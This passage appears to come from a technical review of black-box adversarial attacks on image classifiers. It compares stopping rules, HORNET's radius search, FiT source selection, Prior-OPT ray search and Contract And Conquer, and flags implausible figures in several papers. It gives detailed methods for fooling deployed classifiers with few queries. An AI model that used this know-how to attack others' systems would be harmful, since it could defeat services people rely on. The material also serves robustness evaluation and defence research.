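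The training models' output helps to find the cause of a failure. If they still give the right label, the underlying attack is too weak. If they are wrong and the validation model is right, the perturbation does not transfer. Liu and colleagues tested two older attacks that show the difference. The original style attack fooled the training models on only 54.2% of images and the target on 12.4%. ReColor, which changes colours, fooled the training models on 89.7% and the target on 9.1%. More steps or a better optimiser might help the style attack, while ReColor needs a perturbation direction that also fools other models.

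Returning the last image makes sense under the total score, because a failed image scores zero whatever the size of its perturbation, but it is harder to justify when people will see the images. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images never pass, and 60 of those fool the target anyway at radius 20. Leaving out all 200 would lose 60 successes but lower the total score by only 60 × 0.05/1,000 = 0.3 percentage points, and it would remove 140 very noisy failures. Someone measuring robustness should keep these images in the count and report that the attack found no sufficient radius on the list, instead of recording 20 as the radius they need.

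### A small norm that people still notice

The rule minimises the perturbation radius, which is only a rough measure of what people see. At a radius of 8, two neighbouring pixels of the same grey can end up 16 levels apart, because one can rise by 8 while the other falls by 8. Such contrasts are easiest to see in smooth regions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ℓp norms measure visibility poorly and that some of their own DTMI-FGSM perturbations are noticeable.

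Style changes have the same problem, as the viewers' ratings in Fazlija and colleagues' study showed. The validation model's output could not have revealed this, because the rule checks only the probability for the true class.

A perceptual measure could replace the norm in the list of budgets. LPIPS, for example, compares two images by the activations they produce inside a neural network. Wang and colleagues used an LPIPS limit of 0.0258 to compare their attack fairly with one that had no ℓ∞ limit. An attacker could raise the LPIPS limit step by step under the same stopping rule. A perceptual measure only estimates human judgement, though, so a test that depends on invisibility needs people to look at the images, including those on which the attack failed.

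## Using a few queries to the target instead

Most of the failures above arise because the attacker never learns whether an image fools the target. With some targets, the attacker can find out. For example, an online classifier may return a label for any submitted image, and the attacker can compare that label with the true class.

With only five such answers per image, an attacker using the default list can try radii of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 on the target and keep the first image that works. That makes them the oracle from the discussion of fair tests. If a larger radius always worked whenever a smaller one did, three queries per image would be enough, because the attacker could start in the middle of the list and rule out about half of the remaining radii with each query.

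These queries help with the size of the change but not its direction.

### Doubling and halving the radius

HORNET, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, searches for the radius without a preset list. It treats each image separately:

1. Run a fixed-budget attack on a source model at a small radius, and send the result to the target.
2. If the target still gives the right label, double the radius and run the attack again. Continue until an image fools the target.
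3. Take the last radius that failed and the first that worked as the two ends of an interval.
4. Run the attack at the midpoint. If the new image fools the target, the midpoint becomes the upper end, and otherwise it becomes the lower end.
5. Repeat step 4 until the queries run out, and return the smallest change that fooled the target.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, Wu and colleagues start at a radius of 1 level and allow 20 queries. Suppose that an attack fools the target at every radius from 10.6 up:

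| Query | Radius | Target fooled? | Where the required radius must lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | above 1 |
| 2 | 2 | no | above 2 |
| 3 | 4 | no | above 4 |
| 4 | 8 | no | above 8 |
| 5 | 16 | yes | 8 to 16 |
| 6 | 12 | yes | 8 to 12 |
| 7 | 10 | no | 10 to 12 |
| 8 | 11 | yes | 10 to 11 |

After eight queries, the attacker has a working image at radius 11. Each query requires a new run of the attack, so a ten-step attack would take 80 gradient steps. The stopping rule would take 30 gradient steps to reach radius 12.

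The last column of the table is correct only if an attack that succeeds at one radius also succeeds at every larger one. Suppose the attack also fools the target at radii between 5 and 6, then fails again up to 10.6. The search would try the same eight radii and return 11, about twice the change needed. A line search, which tries every radius on a list in order, could find the smaller success if its list included a radius in that range. With either search, the attacker has seen the returned image fool the target, so the attack still works even if the change is larger than necessary. The exception is a target that adds random noise before classifying, which may label the same image differently the next time.

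One line of HORNET's published pseudocode needs correcting before it is implemented. After the doubling phase, it stores the last image that failed instead of the first that worked. The later search can't replace that image, because the pseudocode accepts only smaller changes, so the procedure would return the failed image. The paper's high success rates suggest that this is a misprint.

### What the HORNET tests compared

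Wu and colleagues combined HORNET with 41 implementations of fixed-budget attacks and tested more than 1,700 configurations of attack, source and target on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But their main comparison runs only one attack, PGD, on one undefended CIFAR-10 network and tests the resulting images on four defended networks. HORNET fooled these four targets 98.1% of the time on average, compared with 75.2% for a line search in fixed steps.

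The paper names the line search after Liu, Zhang and Zhang, but their rule uses a validation model and never queries the target. The line search has no validation model and instead tries radii up to 0.3 on the target, in steps of 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale, keeping the smallest change that fools it. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using queries, so its result is not evidence against the validation rule.

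The two searches also had different limits. The line search stopped at 0.3, or about 77 levels, while HORNET could go up to 1.0, which allows any pixel value to become any other. Some of HORNET's extra successes may be images with more noise than the line search could use. The results on individual targets fit this explanation. Both searches succeeded at least 99.9% of the time on the target that needed the smallest changes, and the gap appeared only on the other three.

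The line search is also at a disadvantage because its first step is so large. The step is 0.02, or about 5 pixel levels, and an undefended CIFAR-10 network typically fails at about 1 level. When Wu and colleagues ran the line search using PGD with full access to such a network, it succeeded on every image, but its median radius was exactly 0.02 and its optimality score was 0.00. A finer list of radii would have improved the score without any change to the method.

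More usefully, Wu and colleagues varied the number of queries for three CIFAR-10 targets and found that both the success rate and the median size of the change stopped improving much after 5 to 7 queries. That is plausible for the success rate, since seven queries are enough to try radii from 1 to 64, doubling each time.

Using more source models helped against the hardest targets. One of these targets used randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of the image, and another tried to clean the image before classifying it. With the APGD attack under the ℓ∞ norm, images built on the single undefended network fooled the smoothing target 70.2% of the time and the cleaning target 53.9% of the time. When the attack could use all the models except the target and keep the smallest change that worked, these rates rose to 96.4% and 98.4%.

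### Median radii that look wrong

The table shows the median radii from the appendix to the HORNET paper, on a 0-to-1 scale. Some are hard to believe. The middle columns are for HORNET and the last is for the line search. BIM is another iterated version of FGSM.

| Attack | Undefended network, full access | Adversarially trained target | Same target, line search |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.220 |
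| PGD | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.240 |
| BIM | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.300 |
| FGSM | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.180 |

According to the middle columns, transfer attacks fool the adversarially trained network about as easily as full-access attacks fool the undefended one. A median of 0.005 would mean changes of about 1.3 levels are enough for half of the images.

The code that Wu and colleagues released identifies this target as a 2023 network by Wang and co-authors. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, lists its accuracy as 92.44% on unaltered images and 67.31% under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255, or 0.031. Even with full access to the network, AutoAttack at that radius leaves only 32.7% of images misclassified, including those the network already got wrong. A transfer attack from an undefended network could hardly fool half of the images with a change of 0.005, about a sixth of that radius.

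The line search's medians support the same conclusion. The search used the same attacks on the same source model, so its medians should exceed HORNET's by roughly one step of 0.02, but they exceed them by 0.17 or more. For HORNET's medians to be right, most images would have to fool the target at 0.005 but fail to fool it at 0.02, 0.04 and every other radius on the list up to at least 0.16.

The HORNET medians nearly match those for the undefended source network, so the program may have recorded the change needed to fool the source instead of the target. Whatever the cause, these medians should not be cited as the target's robustness. The optimality scores probably depend on the same distances, and the finding that the size of the change levels off after 5 to 7 queries may too. The success rates do not depend on them.

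### Using queries to choose a source model

Queries can also show which source model gives a good direction. To compare directions, Maho and colleagues place each transfer attack on a scale between two reference attacks:

$$T = \frac{D_{\text{query}} - D_{\text{transfer}}}{D_{\text{query}} - D_{\text{white}}}$$

*D* is the average ℓ2 distance at which each attack fools the target. The query attack has no source model and uses only the target's labels. A score of 1 means an attack's distance equals that of the white-box attack, 0 means it equals that of the query attack, and a negative score means it is larger than that of the query attack. If the white-box distance were 0.2 and the query distance 10, a score of −0.16 would correspond to a distance of 11.6, and a score of 0.40 to about 6.1.

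The query attack is a hard reference to beat because, for each image, Maho and colleagues took the smallest change that any of three such attacks found. A transfer attack with random resizing and a randomly chosen source model scored −0.16.

The proposed remedy, FiT, multiplies two scores for each candidate source. The first measures how similar the source's predictions are to the target's on 200 ordinary photographs, which the attacker sends to the target once. The second needs no queries. The attacker builds a perturbation on the candidate source, measures how far the image must move in that direction before each of the other source models fails, and prefers the candidate with the shortest average distance. The attacker can recompute the second score for every image.

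| How the attacker chooses | One source model | Three source models |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| By similarity to the target | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| By testing on other source models | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| FiT, which combines both | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Best choice in hindsight | 0.52 | 0.72 |

A few queries can therefore identify a good source, but the attacker can get most of the benefit without them. Testing on other source models raised the score for a single source from −0.16 to 0.38, and the 200 queries added only 0.02 more. This result is encouraging for the validation rule, which also uses models outside the attack to predict what will work on the target. Averaging three random sources did slightly better than choosing one with FiT, so the poor result for random choice applies mainly to attacks that use a single source.

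Attacking a few well-chosen models can also work better than attacking many random ones. Against one small vision transformer, an attack on three models that FiT selected scored 0.56, while an attack on 20 random models scored 0.47.

All these scores still rely on an oracle for the distance. Replacing the oracle means either making a few more queries per image or using a validation model and accepting some loss of accuracy.

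### Improving the direction with thousands of queries

With enough queries, an attacker can improve the direction too. Ray search defines *g*(θ) as the distance to the target's boundary in direction θ and looks for the direction that minimizes it. Measuring *g* in even one direction takes several queries, because the attacker locates the boundary by binary search. Learning how *g* changes across 150,528 dimensions takes many more.

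Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, use source models to reduce this cost. Their main method, Prior-OPT, repeats four steps:

1. For each source model, compute how a small turn of the current direction would change the distance to that model's own boundary. This gradient is the "prior".
2. Measure on the target how *g* changes with a small turn towards each prior.
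3. Try some random turns as well, with one query each to see whether *g* rises or falls, and combine them into a single direction.
4. Weight the priors and the combined random direction by how much they change *g*, and turn the ray accordingly.

A misleading prior should get little weight, because the attacker measures its effect on the target. Ma and colleagues calculate the expected squared cosine between the estimated gradient and the true one:

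$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^2] = A + (1-A)\,\frac{\tfrac{2}{\pi}(q-s-1)+1}{d-s}, \qquad A = \sum_{i=1}^{s}\alpha_i^2$$

Here *d* is the number of values in the image, *s* the number of priors and *q* the total number of priors and random turns. Each α is the cosine between the true gradient and one prior, after removing that prior's overlap with the others. With *q* = 200 on a 224-by-224 colour image, random turns alone give a typical cosine of about 0.03. Adding one prior with a cosine of 0.1 raises this to about 0.10. The analysis assumes that *g* changes smoothly with direction and that its measurements are accurate.

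In tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the average ℓ2 change, with pixel values from 0 to 1, was:

| Target | Queries per image | No source model | One source model | Five source models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2,000 | 21.2 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Swin transformer | 2,000 | 53.4 | 39.4 | 12.1 |
| Swin transformer | 10,000 | 9.9 | 9.6 | 2.6 |

An ℓ2 change of 5.4, spread evenly over the image, is about 3.5 levels per value. One source model helped much more against the ResNet than against the transformer. Against another transformer, ViT, using a single ResNet-50 prior made the result slightly worse, raising the average change after 10,000 queries from 4.6 to 5.2. Adding ConViT, also a transformer, reduced it to 3.6. Choosing source models related to the target therefore still matters, even when the target's answers can correct the source models'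 mistakes.

The method is also slow to start. After 1,000 queries against ViT, Prior-OPT with both source models averaged 26.5, while SQBA, an older attack designed for small numbers of queries, averaged 12.9 with ConViT alone. By 5,000 queries Prior-OPT was ahead, averaging 4.9 to SQBA's 6.2.

### A guarantee that depends on the surrogate

An attacker without suitable source models can train one on the target's outputs. *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) does this separately for each image and proves that, under certain assumptions, the attack must succeed within a fixed number of rounds.

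The attacker first picks about 300 images, out of 10,000 candidates, that are closest to the photograph under attack. They ask the target to label these images and train a small network, the surrogate, to reproduce the labels. They then attack the surrogate within a radius δ and send the result to the target. If it fails, they add the image and the target's label to the training data, retrain the surrogate, and search again in a smaller region around the failed image. Each new step can be at most *t* times as long as the last, where *t* is just below 1.

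The proof relies on these steps becoming very short. Eventually, two successive images are so close that the surrogate must give them the same label. The newer image fools the surrogate, so that label is wrong. But the surrogate has learned to reproduce the target's label for the older image, so the target must also have misclassified the older one. This happens by round *n* − 1 once

$$t^{\,n-1} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta\gamma}$$

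In this formula, ε is a lower bound on the surrogate's margin, not a radius. The margin is half the gap between the surrogate's top two class probabilities, and it must exceed ε on all the surrogate's training data. The constant γ limits how fast the surrogate's output can change.

The proof also makes the strong assumption that the attack on the surrogate succeeds in every round. If the target correctly classifies every image within δ, no adversarial example exists in that range, and the assumption must eventually fail. The theorem therefore implies only that either the attack fools the target or the search on the surrogate fails, so it can't show in advance that a given target is vulnerable.

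The number of rounds can also exceed the query budget. The experiments use *t* = 0.99 and δ = 0.125. If the margin is 0.1 and the surrogate can lose half its confidence over a change of 2 levels, γ is at least 64 and the bound is about 440 rounds. With a budget of 500 queries, the attacker has only 200 left after labelling the first 300 images.

The method fooled an ImageNet ResNet-50 on all 100 test photographs, using 488 queries and an ℓ∞ change of 0.153 (39/255) on average. GeoDA, a query attack without a surrogate, also succeeded every time, with an average change of 0.180. These sizes need checking, because the average of 0.153 is larger than the stated search radius of 0.125. Square Attack's results have a similar problem, because the reported change is 0.250 but the stated limit is 32/255 (about 0.125).

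### Matching the method to the access

The best use of queries depends on whether the attacker has a few in total or a few for every image.

| Queries available | Reasonable approach | Total for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stopping rule with a validation model | 0 |
| A few hundred in total | Stopping rule, with queries used to tune it | about 200 |
| 5 to 7 per image | Search for the radius on the target | 5,000 to 7,000 |
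| About 500 per image, no good source models | Contract And Conquer | about 490,000 |
| Several thousand per image | Ray search with priors | 2 to 10 million |

An attacker with only 200 queries for the whole set should use them to choose the threshold η, since it affects every image. They could run the attack on 40 images at all five default radii, send every result to the target, and see which threshold would have worked best. If the attack succeeds on 70% of the images at the chosen threshold, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to rule out a very bad threshold but not to choose between two similar ones.

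If the attacker can make a few queries per image, the validation model can still save some queries by providing the starting radius. Suppose the stopping rule chooses 12 for the image that needs 10.6. The attacker queries the target at 12, 8, 10 and 11 and reaches the same answer as HORNET with four queries instead of eight. If the image at 12 had failed, the attacker would have moved up to 16. None of these papers tests this combination, but it would be easy to add to a comparison of the two methods.

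Sending thousands of queries per image is practical only if the target allows it. Liu and colleagues point out that heavy querying makes an attack easy to detect. A service may also charge for each query or limit their number. People who test their own classifier don't have these constraints, so they can run all the methods to see how much each level of access would help an attacker.
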